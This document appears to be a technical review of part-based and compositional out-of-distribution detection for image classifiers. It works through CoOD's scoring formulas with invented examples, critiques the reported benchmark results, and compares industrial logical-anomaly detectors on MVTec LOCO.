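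In *Interpretable Out-Of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification*, Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues (2023) use missing parts directly as evidence that an image is out-of-distribution. They leave a trained convolutional classifier unchanged and learn four or six pattern detectors, either for the whole dataset or for each class. Each detector is a vector that they compare with the features at every position in the classifier's last feature map, keeping the best match. Training makes each detector respond to a single small region per image, and different detectors to different regions, without anyone specifying which parts to look for.

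The same group extended the method in a detector called CODE, which Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues (2023), in *Contextualised Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pattern Identification*, define as

$$C(x) = \sum_{c} P(c\mid x)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma\!\left(\frac{H_i^{c}(x)-\mu_i^{c}}{s_i^{c}}\right).$$

Here $P(c \mid x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$, $n$ is the number of patterns per class, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $H_i^c(x)$ is the best match for pattern $i$. That match has mean $\mu_i^c$ and standard deviation $s_i^c$ over the training images of class $c$.

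A pattern that matches as well as usual contributes 0.5. Suppose the classifier labels a bucket as a basket with full confidence, and its four basket patterns respond to the handle, rim, base and weave. The first three match as usual, but the bucket has no weave, so the fourth match is three standard deviations below normal and contributes only 0.05. The average falls from 0.50 to 0.39. If the four matches vary independently and normally, the average on ordinary baskets has a standard deviation of about 0.10, so the missing weave puts the bucket only about one standard deviation below a typical basket.

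The earlier of the two papers reports results about as good as those of existing methods on four datasets, including ones of bird species and car models. The results depended on both the classifier's architecture and the data. Another test checked whether confidence fell steadily as ID images were gradually blurred, rotated, brightened or made noisier. A detector does better on this test if its confidence falls when a basket is rotated, even though most users would want it to accept the rotated basket.

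The patterns, or prototypes, that a network learns may not correspond to real parts. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) points out that nothing guarantees that a prototype matches the same part in different images. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) found that a ProtoPNet trained on CUB had a prototype for the red-breasted merganser that seemed to show the back of the head but was confused with the beak and eyes. Naming the parts in advance is one way to reduce this ambiguity.

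### How CoOD finds and scores named parts

CoOD gets its part names by prompting ChatGPT-4o for parts that are large, visible from several angles and useful for telling the object from similar ones, preferably four to six per class. For "shopping basket", the model listed body, handle, rim, base and mesh. For "bucket", it listed the same parts except mesh.

CoOD next looks for each part in the photograph using Grad-CAM, which follows gradients back through the network to show which areas contribute most to a match with a piece of text. The strongest areas become the mask for that part. CoOD blurs the rest of the image to reduce the influence of the kitchen and the other parts, and zooms in on the object. It then computes an embedding for the part and compares it with the part's description.

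The Component Shift Score (CSS) combines these comparisons with the class probability from the original, unblurred image:

$$\text{CSS}(x) = \max_y\; P(y\mid x)\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}_y|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}_y} P(p\mid x_{yp}).$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_y$ is the list of parts for class $y$, and $x_{yp}$ is the image with everything except part $p$ blurred. CSS has almost the same structure as CODE, but it keeps the best class instead of summing over all classes. The full CoOD detector adds a weighted second score, the Compositional Consistency Score, which compares the arrangement of the parts with that in stored training images.

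The table works through three photographs with invented probabilities.

| Photograph | Class | Body | Handle | Rim | Base | Mesh | Part average | CSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary basket | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Smooth bucket | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Basket with handle and base out of view | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

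The class probabilities of the ordinary basket and the bucket differ by only 0.05, while their CSS values differ by 0.22. But the third photograph, an ordinary basket cut off by the frame, scores the same as the bucket. The average gives every part equal weight, so two missing parts that are weak evidence of the class count for as much as the weave.

Giving the mesh a weight of 0.6 and the other parts 0.1 each would solve the problem in this example, because the bucket would score 0.29 and the cropped basket 0.61. But choosing those weights requires knowing in advance which part will distinguish baskets from unknown objects. If the unknown object were a woven tray, its missing handle would barely lower its score with these weights.

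Multiplying the class and part terms may look like a strict test that an object fails if one part is wrong, but it isn't. The printed formula uses no temperature, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1. By the approximation used earlier for MCM,

$$\log \text{CSS}_y \approx (s_y - \bar{s}) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}_y|}\sum_{p}(s_{yp} - \bar{s}_{yp}) + \text{constant},$$

where $s_{yp}$ is the similarity between a part's embedding and its description, and $\bar{s}_{yp}$ is its average similarity to the competing descriptions. The product therefore behaves almost like a sum. If the match for the mesh falls by 0.10, a five-part score falls by only 0.02.

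### Why more parts should help

Liu, Chang and colleagues give a counting argument for using several parts. Suppose a detector finds each expected part with probability $\psi_{\text{in}}$ in an ID image and a lower probability $\psi_{\text{out}}$ in an OOD image. If the parts are independent, the number found out of $n$ follows a binomial distribution, and the ID and OOD distributions overlap less as $n$ grows.

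In this example, $\psi_{\text{in}} = 0.9$, $\psi_{\text{out}} = 0.5$, and the threshold is set to accept exactly 95% of ID images. Because the counts are whole numbers, reaching exactly 95% requires accepting a random subset of the images at the borderline count.

| Number of parts | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD images accepted | 75% | 64% | 33% | 14% | 6% |

The paper's version of the argument is less clear-cut because it uses the lowest whole-number threshold at which no more than 95% of ID images pass. With three parts, an image has to contain all of them, and 73% of ID images and 12.5% of OOD images pass. With four parts, an image needs only three, and 95% of ID images and 31% of OOD images pass. Adding a part seems to increase the number of OOD images missed, but the three-part detector also rejects far more ID images. CSS averages continuous values, so its pass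 rate doesn't jump in this way.

Correlation between the parts weakens the argument more seriously. If $n$ part scores have equal variance and each pair has correlation $\rho$, averaging them reduces noise only as much as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent scores. With $\rho = 0.3$, four parts are worth 2.1 independent ones, twelve are worth 2.8, and no number of parts is worth more than 3.3. Parts of one object share its lighting and viewpoint, and self-attention mixes information between them. Reducing this shared error is one reason why CoOD blurs everything outside the part.

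### How much comes from looking at parts?

Liu, Chang and colleagues also tested a faster version, CoOD-F. It uses the same part names but compares them all with the embedding of the whole image, so it doesn't locate, blur or zoom in on anything. It also leaves out the comparison with training images. The table gives AUROC followed by FPR95 for plain CLIP ViT-B/16. ImageNet-O and ImageNetOOD are two more collections of images from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

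| Test | MCM | CoOD-F | CoOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, four usual OOD sets | 90.2% / 37.6% | 95.4% / 17.9% | 96.2% / 18.6% |
| CUB birds | 75.4% / 73.0% | 92.1% / 31.7% | 95.2% / 22.7% |
| NINCO | 73.6% / 79.6% | 74.4% / 75.6% | 80.0% / 65.8% |
| ImageNet-O | 79.5% / 75.9% | 82.2% / 54.2% | 83.4% / 53.5% |
| ImageNetOOD | 78.3% / 81.0% | 81.8% / 58.6% | 84.6% / 51.4% |

On the four usual sets, CoOD-F accounts for 5.2 of CoOD's 6.0-point gain in AUROC, and its FPR95 is slightly better than the full method's, as it also was with four sets of trained prompts. On CUB, CoOD-F accounts for 16.7 of the 19.8 points. CoOD therefore gets most of its improvement on these two benchmarks without using any local visual features. AUROC followed much the same pattern with the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, rising on CUB from 77.6% to 94.9% with CoOD-F and 96.4% with the full method.

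The NINCO results better support looking at parts, because the names alone add only 0.8 points and the full method adds 6.4. However, unlike CoOD-F, the full method both scores local regions and uses stored training images, so a NINCO result for CSS alone would show how much the regions contribute. A gain of this size is also possible without regions. Meza De la Jara and colleagues, starting from almost the same MCM result, reached an AUROC of 81.0% on NINCO by combining layers of the whole-image class token.

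On NINCO, with CoOp's trained prompts, the paper lists the same figures for CoOD-F as for CoOp alone, an AUROC of 70.2% and an FPR95 of 81.5%. Either the part names made no difference or the table repeats a row by mistake. Full CoOD reached an AUROC of 80.6% and an FPR95 of 52.2% with the same prompts.

CoOD's lead on the four usual sets is also in some doubt. Liu, Chang and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 22.3% for CSP, but Meza De la Jara and colleagues reported 17.51%, which would put CSP ahead of CoOD. CSP needs a pool of extra text labels, whereas CoOD needs a list of parts and some training images.

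Local evidence should help most with objects that have distinct parts. To test this, Liu, Chang and colleagues selected 54 ImageNet classes (ImageNet-54). On these classes, FPR95 was 23.9% for MCM, 13.9% for CoOD-F, which uses the names alone, and 9.7% for the full method, CoOD. CoOD beat CoOD-F by 4.2 points there, but not on the complete ImageNet, where many classes have no clear parts. For example, the only part the vocabulary lists for a tennis ball is its "surface".

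### One part does nearly all the work

If CoOD's success came from having several independent pieces of evidence, its performance should improve as the number of parts grows. Liu, Chang and colleagues varied the number of parts on CUB, where using zero parts is the same as using MCM.

| Number of parts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 75.4% | 95.8% | 96.4% | 96.5% | 96.6% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
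| FPR95 | 73.0% | 18.7% | 17.2% | 16.5% | 15.8% | 19.0% | 21.3% |

The first part adds 20.4 points of AUROC and the next three together add 0.8. The paper's list of names gives that first part as "body", although its discussion uses a bird's head as the example. A mask of the body covers much of the bird, so the one-part version is close to an ordinary foreground detector. (The four-part result is also better than the 95.2% and 22.7% in the main comparison, so some setting must have differed.)

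These figures allow a rough test of whether the parts' scores are independent. If ID and OOD scores are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 95.8% means their averages are 2.4 standard deviations apart. Four independent parts of equal quality would double that distance and raise AUROC to 99.97%. The measured 96.6% corresponds to a distance of 2.6, about what 1.1 independent parts would give, which implies a correlation of about 0.86 between the four parts' scores.

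That estimate is crude. The detector also uses the class probability and may use the comparison with training images, and adding parts doesn't by itself strengthen either. The parts also differ in quality. But the result is so far from 99.97% that the evidence from a bird's head, body, wings and legs can't be close to independent.

Correlation between parts can explain why the gains level off, but if all the parts were equally good and equally correlated, twelve wouldn't do worse than four. The extra parts must be less reliable, and the average weights all parts equally. Suppose four good parts each separate ID from OOD images by $\mu$ standard deviations, and we add eight that carry no information. If all the parts are independent, the separation falls from $2\mu$ to $4\mu/\sqrt{12} = 1.15\mu$. The same dilution occurred earlier when a block of patches was larger than the anomaly.

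Liu, Chang and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of representing tiny or low-resolution parts. They try to avoid this problem with a prompt that merges closely related parts, for instance replacing "left leg" and "right leg" with "limb". Weighting each part by its reliability on held-out ID images would test whether equal weighting also contributes to the decline.

A fair test of the one-part result would be to run MCM without part names on the same photographs, after blurring the background and enlarging the bird. If AUROC rose to about 95%, removing the background would explain nearly all of the result. If it stayed near 75%, the cause would have to be the text or the training images.

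### What the formula leaves unexplained

Removing the background can't explain CoOD-F, which sees only the whole-image embedding and still raises AUROC on CUB from 75.4% to 92.1%. Its printed formula is

$$\max_y\; P(y\mid x)\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}_y|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}_y} \frac{e^{\langle z, t_p\rangle}}{\sum_{p'} e^{\langle z, t_{p'}\rangle}},$$

where $z$ is the image embedding, $t_p$ is the text vector for part $p$ and $\langle z, t_p\rangle$ is their similarity. The formula doesn't specify which parts $p'$ the denominator includes.

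If the softmax is taken over the parts of class $y$, the fractions add up to 1 for every image, and the score becomes $P(y\mid x)/|\mathcal{P}_y|$. All the birds in CUB have the same number of parts, so this score would rank the photographs exactly as MCM does, with an AUROC of 75.4%. The one-part version of CSS has the same problem, because a softmax over a single part always equals 1.

On ImageNet, class probabilities at a temperature of 1 differ by only about 10%, so dividing by the number of parts would affect the scores more than those differences do. Almost every photograph would get its score from one of the few classes with a single part, such as tennis balls and pucks. The detector in the experiments evidently did not compute its scores this way.

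Including every class's part names in the denominator isn't enough either. All the birds share the names "head", "body", "wing" and "legs", so the fractions for those four names would still add up to 1. The text would also have to name the species, as in "the wing of an indigo bunting", or the denominator would have to include phrases from outside the part list.

If the text mentions the species, CoOD-F is close to MCM with a different description of each class. By the same approximation as before, and leaving out a constant, its logarithm is

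$$z\cdot\Big[(\mathbf{t}_y - \bar{\mathbf{t}}) + (\bar{\mathbf{t}}_{y,\text{parts}} - \bar{\mathbf{t}}_{\text{all parts}})\Big],$$

so for a given class the score still depends on a single direction in the embedding. Any gain would come from better text, not from a smaller region.

A 17-point gain from better text would be remarkable, since in the same experiments CoOp, which learned its wording from 20 labelled images per class, raised MCM's AUROC on CUB only from 75.4% to 80.4%. EOE, which adds the names of possible OOD classes, reached 77.8% without trained prompts. The CoOD-F result could still be right, but these comparisons make it the one most in need of independent replication. A replication could start by averaging the class and part vectors and running ordinary MCM with the averaged vectors.

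### Do the names or the regions matter?

Several of Liu, Chang and colleagues' experiments change one ingredient at a time. On ImageNet-54, they built up the part score in stages.

| Version | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.5% | 24.0% |
| CSS without blurring | 94.8% | 19.8% |
| CSS with blurring | 95.9% | 16.1% |
| CSS with blurring and zoom | 96.6% | 14.3% |
| Full CoOD | 97.8% | 9.7% |

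Blurring and zooming together lower FPR95 by 5.5 points with the same part names, which is the clearest evidence that isolating the parts visually helps. This fits the explanation that part vectors otherwise pick up too much from their surroundings, although zooming also gives the network more pixels of the object. Even with both steps, CSS does no better on FPR95 than CoOD-F, which reached 13.9% on the same classes using the whole-image embedding.

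Another version replaces the named parts with a vocabulary of visual parts, made by clustering superpixels (small groups of similar neighbouring pixels). Compared with the named version, its AUROC was 0.5 points lower and its FPR95 was 1.8 points higher on ImageNet-54. On CUB, AUROC was 2.4 points lower and FPR95 was 9.5 points higher. Names clearly help with birds, but the version without them still did far better than MCM, so text can't be the only source of CoOD's gain. However, if its clusters come from ID images, the visual version has an advantage over MCM, which uses no images of the known classes.

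The quality of the names seems to matter little. When Liu, Chang and colleagues asked the language model for at least five parts per class, including at least one rare or spurious one, AUROC on ImageNet-54 fell by 0.1 points and FPR95 rose by 0.6. They reasonably take this as a sign of robustness, but it may also mean that the score depends less on finding the intended parts than it was designed to.

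One bad name among five has only a fifth of the weight, so averaging alone would produce a small effect. A more demanding test would give each class the part names of an unrelated class. If baskets scored by "beak", "wings" and "tail" were still well separated from OOD objects, the method would not depend on the names describing the object's actual parts.

The ordinary vocabulary already contains a few such accidents, because the language model sometimes listed parts for the wrong meaning of an ImageNet class name. ImageNet's "pirate" is a pirate ship, but the listed parts are a hat, coat, sash and boot. Its "plane" is a carpenter's tool, but the parts are a nose, wings, fuselage and tail. Its "amphibian" is an amphibious vehicle, but the parts are a head, body and limbs. Liu, Chang and colleagues describe the vocabulary's error rate as negligible.

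Some of the listed parts are actually surroundings, such as "human" for a seat belt and "plant" for a patio. The list for a drilling platform is "sea", "tower", "supports-legs" and "deck". The paper gives a crane barge as an example of a successful detection, where a whole-image detector mistakes the barge for a drilling platform. But the barge also floats on the sea, so the "sea" entry makes it look more familiar, and other evidence has to outweigh that. A list of named parts can therefore bring back the background problem that the blurring is meant to solve.

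The other example, a blue grosbeak that resembles the known indigo bunting, suits the method better. Unlike the bunting, the grosbeak has orange feathers on its wing. CoOD locates the wing, finds a poor match with the bunting's, and gives the bird a low score. Many birds in the ImageNet vocabulary have the same four parts, and nearly all the dogs have the same six, so the evidence in such cases has to come from how a part looks rather than whether it is present.

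### Unusual views and cost

A detector that averages over parts may reject a known object photographed from an angle that hides some of them, such as a basket seen from above with its base out of view. Liu, Chang and colleagues tested this by counting ObjectNet's unusual views of 104 ImageNet classes as ID. The table gives AUROC followed by FPR95.

| Score | ImageNet-104 as ID | ObjectNet-104 as ID |
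|---|---|---|
| MCM | 93.6% / 23.8% | 89.3% / 40.0% |
| CoOD-F | 96.0% / 13.5% | 92.0% / 26.6% |
| CoOD | 97.3% / 10.0% | 93.6% / 23.9% |
| CSP | 97.4% / 11.7% | 99.0% / 4.0% |

CoOD still beats MCM on the unusual views, but its FPR95 more than doubles and CSP does much better. When CoOD received extra labels for possible OOD content, it reached an AUROC of 99.2% and an FPR95 of 3.5%, almost the same as CSP, so the labels seem to matter far more than the parts in this test. A lack of extra labels doesn't fully explain CoOD's weakness, though. ODIN, an older whole-image score that slightly alters the input before measuring the classifier's confidence, doesn't need them either. Its AUROC of 95.1% was higher than CoOD's, while its FPR95 of 26.1% was slightly worse.

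A harder test used sketches, artworks and difficult photographs of 314 known classes as ID and ordinary ImageNet photographs of the other 686 classes as OOD. CoOD-F barely improved on MCM, with an AUROC of 68.3% against 66.3% and almost the same FPR95. Full CoOD reached an AUROC of 79.6% and lowered FPR95 from 80.0% to 58.1%. Liu, Chang and colleagues think this improvement probably comes from comparing how the parts are arranged, because a sketched basket has its handle in the usual place even if it doesn't look like wicker.

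The full method, CoOD, is slow. On a server using the RTX 4090 graphics card, it processed between 0.85 and 1.5 images a second, depending on the number of parts and the points it had to match, compared with 89 for MCM and 85 for CoOD-F. At 1.5 images a second, a test set of 10,000 photographs takes nearly two hours, compared with about two minutes for MCM. On the usual ImageNet benchmark, CoOD's AUROC is 0.8 points higher than CoOD-F's, but its FPR95 is no better.

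Liu, Chang and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to the activation maps and the matching of points between images. They chose these tools over trained segmentation and registration networks to keep the comparison with other detectors fair. A segmentation network could find the handle faster and probably more accurately, but it would also add knowledge from its own training. It would then be hard to tell whether any gain came from region size, as it was with GL-MCM's gain from SAN's vectors.

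## What if every part is familiar but the arrangement is wrong?

A detector that scores each part separately can't detect whether the parts are in the right places. For example, if a cup has its handle on the inside, and its rim, body, handle and base match their descriptions with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the average is 0.875. It would be the same with the handle on the outside, because the positions don't enter the calculation. The same applies to the highest patch score, a count of high-scoring patches and PatchCore's distances. Using a finer grid or better part names wouldn't add positions to any of these calculations.

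In practice the part scores may change slightly, because the rim may hide some of the handle and the handle's vector also contains information about its surroundings. But these changes are not direct evidence that the handle is misplaced.

### Do whole-image embeddings record the arrangement?

An embedding of the whole image could record where the handle is, since a vision transformer adds position information to every patch vector. Whether it does depends on the training objective. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, gave image–text models pairs of captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". On spatial relations, CLIP chose the right caption 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

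They argue that CLIP can do well in training without learning how objects relate to each other, because it can usually match a photograph to its caption by recognising the objects alone. To test this, they cut photographs into nine pieces and shuffled the pieces. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50% of the intact photographs and 28% of the shuffled ones. They call the losses of most models in such tests marginal, which understates a drop of almost half. Still, 28% is far above chance with captions from 5,000 photographs to choose from.

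An image embedding can contain the information needed to pick the right caption even when CLIP picks the wrong one. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested this on computer-generated scenes with two coloured objects. Linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings identified which of eight colours a given object had 96% of the time, but CLIP itself picked the caption that paired colours and objects correctly only 58% of the time. A learned linear map on the text embeddings raised this to 95% without any change to the image network.

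Unlike colour, left and right are relations between two objects. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) tested ten CLIP-like networks on these relations and found two separate failures. On clean photographs of two objects, a linear classifier could determine from the embedding which object was on the left with 77% to 99% accuracy, but matching images to captions did no better than chance. The second test pasted two objects onto a plain background and rotated their positions in steps of 90°, so that only the relation changed. Classifiers could then determine from the embedding almost perfectly whether the pair was horizontal or vertical, but for nine of the ten networks, no classifier could determine which object was on which side.

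The patch vectors still contained the answer. To recover it, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou replaced the plain average with one weighted by position,

$$X = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j x_j\,\mathbf{p}_j,$$

where $\mathbf{p}_j$ is the vector of patch $j$ in text space and $x_j$ runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. Comparing $X$ with the text vector for "dog" gives a higher value when the dog is on the right. In a collection of 118,287 photographs, this raised accuracy at telling a left–right arrangement from its reverse from 51–53% to 81–96%. The user has to specify the relation, however, and the experiments used whole objects, not parts of one object.

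Training can teach relations in some conditions. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) found that CLIP-style models trained on synthetic images learn left and right and can apply them to new pairs of objects. But when Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 small CLIP models on natural photographs, accuracy stayed at about 50% even when every caption included a true relation.

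Some networks do much better than others when the arrangement of the parts determines what the object is. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, generated pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square pieces form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A vision transformer trained on class labels recognised both pictures in 23.6% of pairs. SigLIP, an image–text network of the same size with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, recognised both in 77.8%. Networks that use only small patches scored between 1% and 6%, close to chance.

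A misplaced cup handle is probably harder to detect than a wolf rearranged into an elephant. A classifier has to distinguish wolves from elephants, but it can label every training image correctly without using the position of a cup's handle. Even if the embedding records that position, MCM can make little use of it, because the word "cup" doesn't specify where the handle belongs.

### How CoOD compares arrangements

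CoOD's second score, the Compositional Consistency Score (CCS), compares the positions of an object's parts with those in photographs of known objects, so it needs ID images, unlike MCM. Liu and colleagues keep 1% of the training set as references, chosen to be as varied as possible. For ImageNet, that would be about 13 images per class.

For each candidate class, CCS selects the four patches in each part whose vectors are closest to the vector for the whole part. It pairs these key patches one to one with those of a reference image, so that the paired vectors are as similar as possible overall. It then fits an affine transform $\mathcal{M}$, which can shift, rotate, stretch, shear or mirror the points, to bring each key patch as close as it can to its partner. After trying all the references, it keeps the one with the smallest average misalignment. The score is

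$$\text{CCS}(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{K}} e^{-\lVert \mathcal{M}(\mathbf{e}_i)-\mathbf{e}_j\rVert^2}\,\langle \mathbf{z}_i,\mathbf{z}_j\rangle,$$

where $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of pairs, $\mathbf{e}_i$ and $\mathbf{e}_j$ are the positions of two paired patches, and $\langle \mathbf{z}_i,\mathbf{z}_j\rangle$ is the similarity of their vectors.

The following example uses four points with invented coordinates. The reference is an ordinary cup, and the test cup has its handle inside. The last two columns show the misalignment left after the best affine fit, and the exponential weight computed from it.

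| Point | Reference cup | Test cup | Misalignment | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left rim | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Right rim | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Base | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Handle | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.45 | 0.12 |

The average weight is 0.62. If every pair of vectors has a similarity of 0.9, the test cup scores 0.55. An ordinary cup scores 0.90 even if the photograph is tilted, mirrored or taken close up, because the transform removes those differences.

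The fit moves the three correct points out of place to bring the handle closer to its usual position, which hides some of the error, and how much depends on the direction in which the handle is displaced. If the handle is instead two units too far outside the cup, at (5, 1), the score is 0.81, although the handle has moved just as far. With only three points, not in a line, the transform could match any reference exactly, so the score would contain no information about arrangement.

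CCS also measures appearance, because it multiplies each weight by the similarity of the patches. On the 54 ImageNet classes with clear parts, CCS alone had an AUROC of 96.7% and an FPR95 of 14.2%, almost the same as the part score alone. The OOD images in that test were plants, scenes and textures, whose patches would differ from the references however they were arranged. Some of the benefit of CCS may therefore come just from comparing images with training images. Setting all the exponential weights to 1 would show how much the geometry adds.

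Another weakness of the printed formulas is that CoOD takes the maximum over classes separately for the part score and for CCS, then adds the two. A misassembled cup could therefore get its part score from "cup" and its arrangement score from a different class.

### Tests on similar classes and generated objects

Liu and colleagues built two test sets for compositional OOD. One groups ImageNet classes that have similar parts, such as barber, folding and rocking chairs, or unicycles, tricycles and mountain bikes. Each class in a group is treated as ID in turn, with the others as OOD.

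For the other test, the researchers used an image generator to make pictures of objects with one part in an impossible position. They made the matching ID images with the same random seed and almost the same prompt, but with the part in its normal position. They then removed pictures in which the part's appearance had changed substantially or the object was no longer recognisable.

The table gives AUROC followed by FPR95. Of the competitors without OOD labels, Dual, a CLIP-based score that uses visual similarity, did best on the regrouped classes. CoOD-F is the faster version that doesn't locate the parts.

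| Score | Regrouped ImageNet classes | Generated objects |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 68.8% / 78.0% | 54.5% / 95.5% |
| Dual | 70.0% / 78.7% | 57.5% / 93.5% |
| ViM | 55.6% / 89.3% | 76.3% / 55.4% |
| CoOD-F | 64.6% / 83.4% | 81.1% / 58.0% |
| CoOD | 75.4% / 66.7% | 94.2% / 46.4% |

On the generated objects, CoOD usually scores a correctly assembled object higher than a misassembled one, but it accepts 46.4% of the misassembled ones at the usual threshold. A few correctly assembled objects probably get very low scores, which lowers the threshold.

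The test also seems to have been small. The paper reports 17 FPR95 figures for it, and 14 of them are multiples of 1/112 after rounding, which suggests that it used 112 OOD images. If so, CoOD missed 52 of those images and ViM missed 62. That difference could be due to chance, but the gap in AUROC is too large for chance to explain.

Keeping the seed and most of the prompt fixed is a good way to isolate the arrangement, but the results suggest it didn't do so completely. CoOD-F and ViM both score the whole-image embedding without comparing positions, yet they reach 81.1% and 76.3%. Either the embedding records the misplaced part, or the two sets differ in other ways. For example, the generator may draw impossible objects less cleanly, or a handle inside a cup may be partly hidden. Scoring crops of the parts alone would help separate these explanations, because the crops don't show how the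 parts are arranged.

The ID images in this test are also generated, and the prompts asked for surreal design prototypes. The test can therefore show that CoOD responds to a misplaced part, but not how often it would reject an ordinary photograph of a cup.

The regrouped classes avoid this problem by using real photographs, but they don't isolate arrangement. A unicycle and a tricycle have different numbers of wheels, and a ladle is often made of different material from a wooden spoon. In the group of cups and coffee mugs, many objects fit both labels. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these groups mix composition with other differences. The 5.4-point gain over Dual is evidence that CoOD separates similar classes better, but the gain could come from appearance alone. CoOD's designers also chose the groups, so groups chosen by other researchers would make a more convincing test.

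### Missing and misplaced parts in factory products

MVTec LOCO is an industrial inspection benchmark with real photographs of wrongly assembled products. *SAM-LAD* (2024) reports that it has 2,076 normal images and another 1,568 for testing, across five types of product. According to the survey *Unveiling the Unseen* (2023), its defects are either structural anomalies, which are physical damage such as scratches and dents, or logical anomalies, which break a rule, for example because an object is missing or in the wrong place. One product is a box that should have exactly one pushpin in each of its 15 compartments. Another is a juice bottle whose fruit label should match the juice.

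Patch detectors are good at finding structural anomalies but weak at finding logical ones. *PUAD* (2024) notes that MVTec LOCO revealed this gap in conventional detectors, and that some logical anomalies have no single location. If a bag is missing a screw, for example, no patch shows the defect. Even *LogicAL* (2024), which creates artificial logical anomalies for training, had an AUROC of 84.6% on logical anomalies and 93.6% on structural ones.

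Several detectors record how much of each kind of content an image contains. *Set Features for Anomaly Detection* (2023) treats an image as a set of local features and compares their distribution with that of normal images. Its method detects some faulty bags of screws, while the methods it was compared with stayed near 50% in that category.

Other methods identify the parts first. *Few Shot Part Segmentation Reveals Compositional Logic for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2023) learns to outline parts from five labelled images and reports an average AUROC on logical anomalies 8.5 points higher than earlier methods. In its tests, existing techniques that find parts without labels divided the images arbitrarily. *CSAD* (2024) avoids manual labels by using large pretrained models to produce the outlines that train a small segmentation network. It then compares histograms of the parts with those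 of normal images, and separately checks local and global features. Its AUROC across the whole dataset is 95.3%.

*UniSLAD* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) achieves a good result, 93.1%, without any training on the products. It combines a memory of normal patches with statistics of the whole image, using features from a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

Amounts alone can't reveal every logical anomaly. If someone moves a pushpin into the next compartment, the box still contains 15 pushpins, and a histogram of the whole image stays the same. A separate histogram for each area would detect the change. The cup with its handle inside also has the right parts in the right numbers. High scores on MVTec LOCO therefore don't prove that a method can detect wrong positions, unless these are scored separately from wrong counts and combinations.

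The best results also depend heavily on the camera and lighting. In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) randomly left each test image unchanged, darkened it or zoomed out. Darkening and zooming out don't affect whether the product is correctly assembled, but CSAD's AUROC on logical anomalies fell from 97.7% to 68.1%. SALAD, which learns to recognise unusual layouts of parts from artificial examples, fell from 96.4% to 62.3%.

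Efe and Temizel suggest that these detectors treat any difference from the normal photographs as evidence of a defect. Zooming out reduces the area that each part covers. An affine fit like CoOD's would cancel the change in size, though darker or smaller parts might still have different patch vectors.

They also trained a classifier to tell normal photographs from edited copies, so that it can detect anomalies without comparing test images with normal ones. To make the copies, a person describes the product, a language model turns the description into 20 possible rule violations, and an image editor applies them to normal photographs. People then remove the failed edits. The classifier's AUROC was 94.9% on unchanged images and 94.1% on the mixed set. Without darkened or zoomed-out images in training, it still reached 93.2% and 92.5%.

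This works for a product with a few written rules, but describing violations for 1,000 ImageNet classes would be much harder. Efe and Temizel produced their changes with software, so they make no claims about real changes in camera or lighting.

### Turned cups, flexible bodies and hidden parts

Factory products usually face the camera the same way, but a cup in an ordinary photograph can face any direction. In the four-point example, the misplaced handle is at (1, 1), in the middle of the cup. A normal handle appears in the same place if it points towards the camera. If all the references show cups from the side, this normal cup scores 0.55, the same as the misassembled one. If one reference shows a handle pointing at the camera, the normal cup scores 0.90, but the misassembled cup can match that reference too. Only differences in appearance, such as whether the rim hides part of the handle,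 can then separate them.

Flexible bodies cause a related problem. No affine transform can turn a straight snake into a coiled one, so a detector may reject a known snake in an unfamiliar pose. Liu and colleagues reply that varied reference images cover much of this variation and that anatomy limits most of the rest. A bird can spread its wings, for example, but its head stays at the same end of its body.

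Their reply is reasonable for birds, but the evidence for it is limited. Using ten times as many references raised AUROC by only 0.2 points and lowered FPR95 by 0.2, and they take this as a sign that 1% of the training set is enough. That test used the 54 classes with clear parts, all of which are household objects in ObjectNet, so it gives little evidence about snakes or other animals.

More references can also cause misses, because CCS keeps the best-fitting one. Suppose each reference has a 2% chance of fitting a misassembled object well, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fits is then 23% with 13 references and 93% with 130. The increase would be smaller in practice because real references resemble one another. Still, a collection that covers every pose of a snake will also make more wrong arrangements look normal.

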